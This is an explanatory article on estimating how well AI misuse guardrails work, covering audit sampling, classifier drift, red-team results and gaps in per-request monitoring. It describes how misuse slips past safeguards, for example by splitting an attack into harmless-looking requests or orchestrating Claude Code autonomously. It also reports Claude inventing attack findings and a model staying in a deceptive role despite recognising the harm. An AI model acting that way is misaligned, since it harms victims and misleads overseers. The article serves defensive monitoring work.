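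A sample of 30,000 requests would contain about three misses on average. If reviewers found exactly three, the 95% interval would run from about 20 to 290 misses in the month, which would put recall between 76% and 98%. At one minute per request, reading the sample would take 500 hours. Reading 400 blocks to estimate precision would take less than seven hours, which may help explain why operators find it easier to publish figures for false alarms than for misses.

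*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, as well as how many patients they studied. Both questions apply to an audit too. If the company's reviewers recognise only half of the misses they read, the upper limit rises from about 1,000 to about 2,000. The limit applies only to the traffic the company sampled. Meta's measurement excludes private messages, and a provider's audit would exclude customers with zero data retention unless they agreed to a separate arrangement.

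### Sampling by classifier score

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on allowed requests that the classifier scored as suspicious. Meta similarly samples more heavily from places where violations are more common. The operator has to correct for each request's chance of selection, as with the blocked attempts in the previous section, and every request must have some chance of being selected.

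*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection depends on the number of times people saw it, multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the sampling pool, and Pinterest assigns a typical score to new items that lack one. The system uses the score only to select items, not to label them, so the estimates remain comparable when Pinterest changes the threshold at which it removes content.

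A provider of private chats could usually drop the number of views from the calculation, since normally one person reads each response. It could use the guardrail's own score. Suppose that the company's month of allowed traffic, which includes flagged requests scoring from 0.5 to 0.7, divides as follows:

| Score | Allowed requests | Misses | Reviewers read | Expected misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
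| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 12 |
| Below 0.5 | 984,105 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

Each miss from the higher-scoring group represents five requests, so finding 12 gives the correct estimate of 60 misses. A simple random sample of 3,000 requests would contain 0.3 misses on average. The weighted sample gives the company many more examples for improving its guardrail.

But score-based sampling gives less information about misuse that the classifier scored as harmless. Reviewers will probably find no misses in the 1,000 requests sampled from the lower-scoring group. That result would still be consistent with up to about 2,950 misses among the group's 984,105 requests, three times the limit from the simple random sample. If a reviewer did find one miss, it would add 984 to the estimate. Score-based sampling is therefore better for finding near misses, while an operator worried about misuse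 that its classifier doesn't recognise at all needs a large random sample of low-scoring requests.

Dobi and colleagues found the same trade-off. Giving more weight to the risk score puts more violations in the sample, but beyond a certain point it makes the estimates much less precise. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. Pinterest keeps its absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot see those estimates.

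User reports would be an easier way to find missed misuse, but Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and Pinterest's measured prevalence. Reports are likely to be even less useful on an AI service, whose users have little reason to report their own misuse.

### Mistakes in the audit labels

Reading 30,000 requests is expensive, so operators may use a language model to label them. When Pinterest switched from a purely human process, labelling took about one-fifteenth of the time and cost less than a tenth as much. Before Pinterest launches a new metric, it checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three human reviewers.

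A labelling model also produces false positives, and the base-rate problem is worse here because misuse is even rarer in allowed traffic than in all traffic. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detected violations false. The true rate of misuse among the company's allowed requests is 0.01%, so a labelling model with the same false-positive rate would flag about 33 requests in a sample of 30,000, and 30 of them would be harmless.

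Human reviewers could check the 33 reported misses in less than an hour. This would remove the model's false alarms but wouldn't recover any misses that the model failed to recognise. To estimate those, reviewers would also have to read some of the requests that the model labelled as harmless.

Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to its labelling model only when needed, such as when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It also checks sudden increases in measured prevalence before trusting them, since labelling errors tend to push estimates of rare violations upward. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so Meta may have two people label the same sample and a third settle disagreements.

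### Anthropic's flag rate on production traffic

Providers of AI systems have published few measurements from live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a guardrail that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. The researchers ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

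The flagged requests were not labeled, so the 0.05% flag rate combines correct detections and false alarms. It does give an upper limit on false alarms. Even if every flagged request was harmless, the guardrail would have wrongly flagged only about one harmless request in 2,000, or 500 in a month of a million requests.

The flag rate doesn't measure recall, since a guardrail that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system. The lower rate could result from fewer false alarms, less misuse caught, or a change in traffic. Their own version of the earlier design flagged 0.073%, which makes the reduction much smaller. Two intermediate designs flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one.

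Cunningham and colleagues separately tested the guardrail by paying people to attack it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is encouraging, but the result counts only methods that work on most of the questions, so it would leave out an attacker who got a single harmful answer. It therefore doesn't measure recall, and using "one in 198,000" as the miss rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula would be a mistake.

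An audit of allowed traffic would provide the missing estimate of undetected misuse. It could reasonably sample heavily from requests that the first classifier passed to the second and the second cleared, and take a random sample of the other 94.5%.

False-positive rates also depend on who uses the service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports a rate of 1.5% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, and 26% on those in GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. The average rate across all users can therefore be very low even when research chemists find the service almost unusable.

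### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of serious distress. Like misuse, these conversations are hard to measure because they are rare in a huge amount of traffic, though they aren't necessarily misuse themselves.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
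| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages for users are three to seven times those for messages, so reporting only one column could make the problem look much larger or smaller. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people. Of roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

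OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its definitions and methods develop. It also says that detecting a useful share of the relevant conversations means accepting some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. If its detector wrongly flagged only one ordinary message in 20,000, about half of the messages counted in that estimate would be false alarms.

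The announcement doesn't give the detector's recall, false-positive rate or sample size, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but this isn't evidence of how accurately OpenAI detects the conversations.

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards only 27% of the time, and its successor 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests are not representative of average production traffic. The 27% result therefore does not show that the August version failed 73% of distressed users.

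### Public and novel test prompts

Guardrail tests can also make a system look better than it is, particularly if its developers trained it on material similar to the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young concludes that all the models performed substantially worse on the new prompts.

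Part of the decline is simply due to the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would therefore be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even though its recall would be zero on both.

Young also reports each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, so recall can be estimated separately for the two sets. The ranges below allow for the model getting anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts right.

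| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell sharply from one set of prompts to the other. Llama Guard's accuracy halved, but its recall was poor on both sets and may not have changed. IBM's Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

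It is unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse. Young suggests that public prompts may have been in its training data, but acknowledges the new prompts could be different or harder. He wrote them himself, in styles he expected to succeed. One of his examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many providers would consider harmless. With only 145 new prompts, the accuracy figures also have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

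The size of the possible error matters more to an operator than its cause. Suppose the company took its 90% recall from a public benchmark, but the guardrail caught only a third of the harmful requests in its real traffic. With 900 correct blocks, the company would have received 2,700 harmful requests that month and missed 1,800 of them, instead of the 1,000 and 100 it estimated. A random sample of 3,000 allowed requests would probably reveal the mistake, since it would contain five or six misses on average.

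## What a change in blocks or attack types over time can mean

The previous section's estimates describe a single month, but the Alan Turing Institute's list of guardrail evidence also includes trends in attack patterns over time. Monthly blocks may rise or fall because users have changed their behaviour, or because the guardrail, the policy or the software around them has changed.

### The terms behind a monthly total

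A guardrail's blocks consist of the harmful requests it catches and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake:

monthly blocks = traffic × [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

For the company's assistant, this is 1,000,000 × [0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005] = 5,895 blocks, of which 900 are correct and 4,995 are false alarms.

Suppose recall falls from 90% to 50%, because attackers have found wording that the classifier doesn't recognise or because an update has weakened it. Correct blocks fall to 500 and false alarms stay at 4,995, so the company records 5,495 blocks, about 7% fewer than before. The number of harmful requests that get past the guardrail rises from 100 to 500, but a manager looking at the chart of blocks might think that misuse had declined slightly.

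Any of the other three terms could also have reduced blocks to 5,495:

| Possible cause | Correct blocks | False alarms | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic falls to about 932,000 requests | 839 | 4,656 | 15% | 93 |
| Harmful requests fall from 1,000 to 553 | 498 | 4,997 | 9% | 55 |
| Recall falls to 50% | 500 | 4,995 | 9% | 500 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.46% | 900 | 4,595 | 16% | 100 |

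The company knows its own traffic, so it can check the first explanation immediately. Reading a sample of blocks each month would show whether precision had fallen from 15% to 9%. To distinguish fewer harmful requests from lower recall, the company would have to sample allowed traffic as well, because both leave about 500 correct blocks.

Changes can also cancel out, so a flat block count is no evidence that nothing has changed. If harmful requests doubled to 2,000 while recall halved to 45%, the company would record 5,890 blocks, five fewer than before, but misses would rise from 100 to 1,100.

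The false-positive rate depends partly on who the customers are. Suppose a chemistry laboratory joins the service and sends 10,000 harmless requests a month, which increases traffic by 1%. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 26% of them, the rate an earlier Anthropic system had on difficult chemistry questions, the company will record 2,600 more blocks. Total blocks will rise by 44% even though misuse hasn't increased.

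Retries inflate both traffic and blocks. If an update to the company's app makes it automatically resend one in ten blocked requests, the 5,495 blocks after the fall in recall become about 6,045. The chart then shows a small rise instead of a small fall. Merging retries before counting, as described earlier, removes this effect.

A single user can matter more than all of these. One script sent 700 of the month's blocked requests. If its owner gave up, blocks would fall to 5,195, a larger drop than if the guardrail lost almost half its recall.

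A change of policy can alter prevalence and recall without affecting the number of blocks. Suppose the company bans gambling advice in June. It already receives 2,000 requests for such advice each month, and its classifier blocks 10 of them by accident. Under the new policy these requests count as harmful, so harmful requests triple to 3,000 a month and recall drops from 90% to 30%, but the guardrail still makes 5,895 blocks. Blocks will rise only when somebody updates the classifier, perhaps weeks later, and readers of the chart may then mistake the rise for an increase in requests for gambling advice.

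### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied how attackers' use of the company's AI service changed over a year. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack methods and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They counted 13,873 observed actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue.

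That is an average of 16.7 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. These numbers are close, so an "action" is probably one technique used by one account, however many times the account used it. If so, someone who asked for malware every day for a month would count the same as someone who asked once.

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to help prepare attacks, with 560 (67%) using it to develop malware and about 65% to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

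The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. Guru and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Part | Points | What the score takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the risk of the interface, with coding tools and programmatic access scoring highest |
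| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or possible consequences |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Anthropic adds them instead, to catch cases where one part is missing or unclear. Suppose an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working computer worm. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, the product is zero but the sum is 45.

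This is sensible for deciding which cases deserve attention, but it makes the total harder to interpret. The average score in the study was 46.8, so the accidental worm would score close to the average banned account even though its creator meant no harm. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

They found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work without having to become more skilled. Changes in the techniques support this. Between the two halves, account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing, a common way to break in, fell by 8.6%, and the development of tools such as malware fell by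 12%.

### Other explanations for the increase

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers only banned accounts for which the company had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so its 832 accounts are not a random sample. An account that spends weeks inside a victim's network probably leaves more detail than one that asks for a single phishing email. If investigators became better at documenting long operations during the year, more of those accounts would have qualified for the second half of the study, and the share with high scores would have risen.

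Guru and colleagues also give no total for Claude's users, traffic or banned accounts, so nobody can calculate whether dangerous misuse became more common. They say the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the 33.5% and 56.1% are shares of a selected group of accounts. If 521 of the 832 accounts came from the first half and 311 from the second, each half would contain about 175 accounts with medium or higher scores. The share would then have risen only because the number of low-risk accounts fell.

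Recent months can also be incomplete. Anthropic gave an earlier, 11-month version of the data to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. That version included 793 accounts, or about 72 a month, according to the personal blog jcmunera. Extending the data to 12 months added only 39 accounts. Misuse might have halved in the final month, but investigators may not have finished with the latest accounts.

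Better detection is another possible cause, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. It will be a bigger problem if the study is repeated, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk accounts. Anthropic should therefore find more of these accounts next year even if their number stays the same.

The risk score depends partly on the guardrails, because safety-classifier scores contribute to its impact part. A new classifier that gives higher scores would therefore raise an account's risk score even if the person's behavior hadn't changed. If risk scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a modest increase of about six points per account would raise the share above a fixed threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. It is unclear whether the same version of the classifiers scored both halves. If it did, this explanation is mostly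 ruled out.

Guru and colleagues did check one component of the score, Claude's grade of each account's technical sophistication. Removing that grade barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts (rank correlation 0.96), which is good evidence that it doesn't determine which accounts score highest. But the check didn't remove the classifier scores, and it compared accounts with each other rather than comparing the two halves of the year.

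A shift towards coding tools may not explain a rise in the average score, even though the score gives more points for access through Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between accounts that used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only coding tools.

Improvements in the model could matter more. The vulnerability part of the score rises with the model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and developers release more capable models over time. The same request from the same person could therefore score higher in February than in the previous April. That might well be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the model rather than from a change in the attackers.

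The changes in techniques are the best evidence for Anthropic's interpretation, because an analyst can calculate them without using the risk score. But they are much smaller than the change in scores. Guru and colleagues report that the most common techniques changed little over the year and that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Either the scores reflect something important that a list of techniques leaves out, or the methods of detection and scoring changed. Rescoring every account with a single version of the classifiers would help show which explanation is right.

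Verizon drew a less alarming conclusion from the earlier version of the data. It said AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, but warned that rapid progress might already have made this out of date (CGTN, 2026). According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved less common techniques with few existing malware examples. Both conclusions could be right, because attackers can do more damage with familiar techniques by using them faster.

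### Behaviour without a category

A chart of attack types can omit the most important change, as the account with the highest risk score shows. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and disclosed its espionage campaign in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools so the model could run an attack itself, not just advise on one. Claude scanned networks, exploited a weakness in a public server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to get further into the victim's systems. People chose the overall strategy and directed the final theft of data.

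GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because it had automated the sequence of steps. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions to existing ATT&CK categories, but those categories did not include autonomous orchestration of an attack or decisions by an AI about where to go next. If such behaviour had doubled during the year, no ATT&CK category would have recorded the increase.

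Adding a category later solves the problem only for new cases. MITRE says its October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds techniques that target or use AI. Any technique new in that version will have a count of zero in Anthropic's study, whatever the accounts did, and a rise from zero in a later study would partly reflect the new label. The same version restored a technique for attacks on mobile phones that MITRE had last included in version 11. A company that adopted each version as it appeared would see that technique disappear from its records for years and then return.

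Repeating the study exactly would already be difficult. The most common tactic it found was Defense Evasion, which 84.4% of the accounts used, and MITRE split that tactic in two a few weeks after the study period ended. Cymulate's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Changes & Operationalization* adds that the same ATT&CK release restructured Impair Defenses, a technique that more than half of the accounts used. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, but *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) notes that tools built on it typically remain tied to the version that was current when developers made them. Two teams can therefore classify the same month's attacks under different versions without noticing.

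### How Sangfor's guardrail changed in production

Some guardrails change much more often than ATT&CK does. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The first version went into production on 30 March 2026, and the paper covers six updates over about the next two months. Three responded to new types of jailbreak and three to kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not learned to recognise.

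Each update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail is failing on something new and collect at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, and checks their labels. It keeps every example that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new guardrail from the original base model on all the data collected so far. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the previous manual process.

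This is an impressive improvement in speed, but it makes the log harder to interpret. Ming and colleagues report how the first version and an updated version performed on two of the new threats. The table applies their rates to an invented month with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests of each kind:

| Requests | Guardrail | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
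| Gambling | First version | 426 | 178 | 604 |
| Gambling | Updated version | 989 | 15 | 1,004 |
| One new style of jailbreak | First version | 974 | 669 | 1,643 |
| One new style of jailbreak | Updated version | 977 | 17 | 994 |

Both updates made the guardrail much more accurate. One increased gambling blocks by 66% and the other reduced jailbreak blocks by 40%, although users made the same requests before and after. An analyst who looked only at the totals might wrongly report that gambling requests had surged and jailbreak attempts had declined.

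Counts of new threats have a similar weakness. Sangfor added 15 threats to its list between April and June, and the automated process handled 14 of them. Its staff had previously handled at most three or four a month. The number of new threats in its records roughly doubled once the company could process more, though attackers may have been just as inventive before.

The date a threat enters the records can also be misleading. Sangfor's software looks for new kinds of harmful content by grouping requests that are unlike the training data, but it refers a group to staff only when the group contains at least 30 requests. The recorded start of a new kind of misuse is therefore the date when there had been enough requests for the company to notice it.

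### Comparing two versions of a guardrail

Sangfor's study also demonstrates one way to separate changes in a guardrail from changes in its users. Ming and colleagues ran every version on the same labelled test sets. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Version | Gambling | One new style of jailbreak | General moderation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 84 | 77 |
| Third update | 60 | 87 | 78 |
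| Fourth update (gambling) | 99 | 87 | 74 |
| Fifth update (jailbreak) | 99 | 98 | 77 |
| Sixth update | 98 | 98 | 77 |

Since the requests are the same in every row, the changes must come from the guardrail. The fourth update made the guardrail much better at handling gambling but slightly worse on a general moderation test. Sangfor's rules allow such a decline if the new version scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

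A fixed test set can't show what users are doing, and it gradually becomes less relevant as their behavior changes. Sangfor kept its test examples separate from its training data, which avoids one common problem, but it chose these threats because its guardrail had failed on them in production. The low scores of the guardrail's first version are therefore evidence about those failures, not an estimate of its recall on all traffic.

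Rerunning old traffic through a new version is closer to real use. If the company's March guardrail blocked 5,895 requests and its June guardrail blocks 5,495 when run on the same March traffic, the difference must come from the guardrail. The company can run this comparison only if it still has the text of March's requests. Output checks are harder to replay, because where the March guardrail blocked a request before it reached the model, there is no answer for the June guardrail to check. A replay also can't show how users would have reworded their requests if the June guardrail had blocked them.

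An overlap period avoids the problem of deleted content. The operator runs both versions on the same live traffic for a few weeks, with one of them in detect-only mode. Suppose the company does this for a month before an update that would unknowingly reduce recall to 50%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions block | 480 | 4,820 | 5,300 |
| Only the old version blocks | 420 | 175 | 595 |
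| Only the new version blocks | 20 | 175 | 195 |

The company doesn't know in advance how many requests in each row are harmful, but it can find out for the last two rows by reading 790 requests, which takes about 13 hours at one minute each. Reviewers would find that the new version loses 420 correct blocks and gains only 20, a net loss of 400, and the company could cancel the update. They don't need to read the 5,300 requests on which the versions agree, since those can't affect the difference.

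The comparison leaves out harmful requests that both versions miss, so it measures the change in correct blocks, not recall. It also applies only to the mix of requests during the overlap. An analyst can reasonably multiply monthly totals from just before the update by 0.93 (5,495 ÷ 5,895) to make them comparable with later ones. But a year earlier, the service may have had different customers and attackers, so the ratio between the versions could have been quite different.

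### Frozen classifiers and repeated audits

An operator that updates its guardrail every few weeks would need a long chain of overlap periods, and the errors in the ratios would accumulate. It is simpler to keep one old version running permanently as a reference, at a fixed threshold and without letting it block anyone. The operator can then update the live guardrail as often as it likes.

If an update reduced the live guardrail's recall, its blocks would fall to 5,495 while the reference classifier continued to flag 5,895 requests, so the company would know at once that its guardrail had changed. But both counts would fall to 5,495 if attackers had found a wording that neither version recognised, or if misuse had declined. A frozen classifier can therefore rule out the guardrail as the cause of a change, but it can't distinguish fewer attacks from better-disguised ones.

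In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a classifier becomes outdated if it isn't retrained. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a classifier on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If 1,000 jailbreaks arrived in both the first month and the last, the classifier would catch 998 and then 945, so a chart of blocked attacks would show a fall of about 5% even though the number of attacks hadn't changed.

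The decline on a real service could be faster or slower. Piet and colleagues chose many of their jailbreaks by popularity on a website, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Blocked attackers learn which wordings fail. A reference classifier that blocks nobody doesn't give them this feedback, though it probably shares some weaknesses with the live guardrail if both come from the same developer. The jailbreaks are also from 2023, so the 5.5% is better evidence that the problem exists than of its current size.

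Retraining the detector every week on its own labels worked much better as protection, reducing the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although Piet and colleagues note that the approach fails against completely new attacks. Weekly retraining also produces a different detector each week, which makes monthly totals hard to compare. An operator can use both a regularly updated guardrail to stop misuse and a frozen one to measure change. Operators that buy their guardrails may not have this choice, because some providers update the underlying models automatically.

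Repeated audits of allowed traffic address the weakness that all these comparisons share. If the company reads a random sample of 30,000 allowed requests each month, it should find about 3 misses when recall is 90% and about 15 when recall is 50%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. A monthly sample of 3,000 would contain an average of 0.3 misses at 90% recall and 1.5 at 50%, and about one sample in five would contain none even at 50% recall.

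Audit results can also change because new reviewers join or experienced ones become stricter or more lenient without noticing. The operator can test for this by hiding already reviewed requests among the new ones. Suppose reviewers marked 50 of 200 requests as violations in March and 60 of the same 200 in June. The reviewers have become stricter, so a similar increase in June's audit results would not be evidence of more misuse. If the written policy has changed, reviewers can label one sample under both versions, as with a change of categories.

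### Finding the date of a change

A change-point test estimates when a series moved to a new level. The simplest kind compares the average number of daily blocks before and after each possible date, then picks the date with the largest difference relative to the usual daily variation. It then estimates how often a difference that large would appear at any date if nothing had changed, for example by shuffling the days thousands of times and repeating the search. The comparison has to cover all possible dates because, if enough dates are checked, the average will always seem to shift at one of them.

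The company's blocks average about 197 a day before the fall in recall and 183 afterwards. If requests arrived independently, the daily count would typically vary by about 14, so nobody could detect the drop in blocks from one day's figures. With a month of data on each side, the drop would be nearly four times its standard error, and the test would probably detect it. Real traffic is less regular. If weekends and scripts increased the daily variation to 40, the same drop would be only slightly larger than its standard error, and the test would probably miss it. Using blocks per thousand requests, comparing Mondays with Mondays, and merging repeated requests all reduce this variation.

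Even a very clear test result gives only the date of a change, not its cause. If the test finds that blocks fell on 12 June, the company can check its records for anything else that happened that day, such as a new classifier, a different threshold, an app update that altered retries or the departure of a large customer. If it released a new classifier and a new policy on the same day, the test can't separate their effects, which is a good reason to introduce them a few weeks apart. If the records show nothing for that day, the cause may be a change in user behaviour or an outside supplier's update that the company never recorded. Slow changes, such as a classifier gradually becoming outdated, are harder to find this way because they have no single date.

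## Misuse that leaves no block in the log

Audits, replays and frozen classifiers all judge requests one at a time, and only those that a service received and kept. An operator can run all three and still overlook misuse that falls into one of four gaps.

| Gap | What the log contains | Would a random audit of allowed requests find the misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The activity lies outside the classifier's scope | Allowed requests | Yes, if the written policy forbids it and reviewers recognise it |
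| Each request looks harmless alone | Allowed requests, often thousands | Not if reviewers judge each request separately |
| The provider doesn't keep the content | At most, decisions without text | No |
| The user moves elsewhere | Nothing after the move | No |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains examples of all four. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases over typical ones, so they are good evidence that the gaps exist but not of how common each one is.

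### Activity outside a classifier's scope

Developers train a classifier to detect certain harms, and a written policy usually forbids many more. Anthropic, whose policy prohibits weapons development, investigated four groups that had used Claude to write weapons software, including guidance code for a rocket and control code for a drone swarm. The company has since launched new classifiers to better detect work on weapons and high-yield explosives. A low count of weapons blocks before then would be weak evidence that few people were using Claude to build weapons.

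A classifier can also cover only part of a category of misuse. Two units that Anthropic links to Iran's domestic security forces used Claude for surveillance. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards allowed many requests to build surveillance software. An analyst who counted only the refusals would have concluded that the safeguards were working.

Audits can find this kind of misuse because reviewers apply the written policy, including any parts the classifier doesn't cover. But reviewers need enough expertise to recognise the misuse, since flight-control code for a missile can look much like code for a civilian drone.

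### Requests that look harmless alone

A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. A reviewer who saw only one of the quote requests would have had no reason to object to it. But in the same account, the manager wrote briefings that described the work as a way around European trade controls.

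The same gap can hide misuse on a large scale. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages. The company with the million-request assistant would take more than two months to reach that much traffic.

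The studio's instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In a few sampled exchanges, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. A guardrail that checks only final answers would have missed that reasoning.

Auditing more requests doesn't close this gap. Suppose one of the company's users splits an attack into 2,000 requests in a month, each of which would look harmless to a careful reviewer. A random audit of 30,000 allowed requests would include about 60 of them, and reviewers would mark all 60 as correct passes. But if the sample included user pseudonyms, someone could notice that one account had sent 60 of the requests and then read that account's traffic in order.

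### How Anthropic detected GTG-1002

An investigator who looks at a whole account can spot misuse that isn't apparent in any single request, as in the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, the group with the highest risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the group's software gave Claude a series of small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

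Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed what it calls "suspicious activity" and had to investigate to find out what it was. Over the next ten days, its staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations. They found the group had targeted about 30 organisations.

Much of the evidence came from patterns across many requests. At the peak of its activity, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than a person could type. Far more data went into the model than text came out, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader. Claude also kept track of the operation across sessions that lasted several days. Even an accurate guardrail can't detect these patterns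 if it scores each request separately, because none of them is visible in a single request.

The investigation also showed that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An analyst who trusted the transcripts could have counted more break-ins by the group than the handful Anthropic confirmed.

Account-level monitoring did not prevent those break-ins. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long it ran before detection. The company said afterwards that it was developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

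Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake political news, and one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. An activist hacker worked for a month with access keys stolen from paying customers, so the attacks appeared under the customers' names. Investigators may have to link several accounts, or separate the users of a single account, before they can see the whole operation.

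### Deleted content and displaced users

Zero data retention is a particular problem for account-level investigations, which may depend on connecting requests sent weeks apart. If the provider keeps times and account identifiers without the text, an investigator could still notice an account that sent 2,000 requests in one night, but couldn't read what the user asked for.

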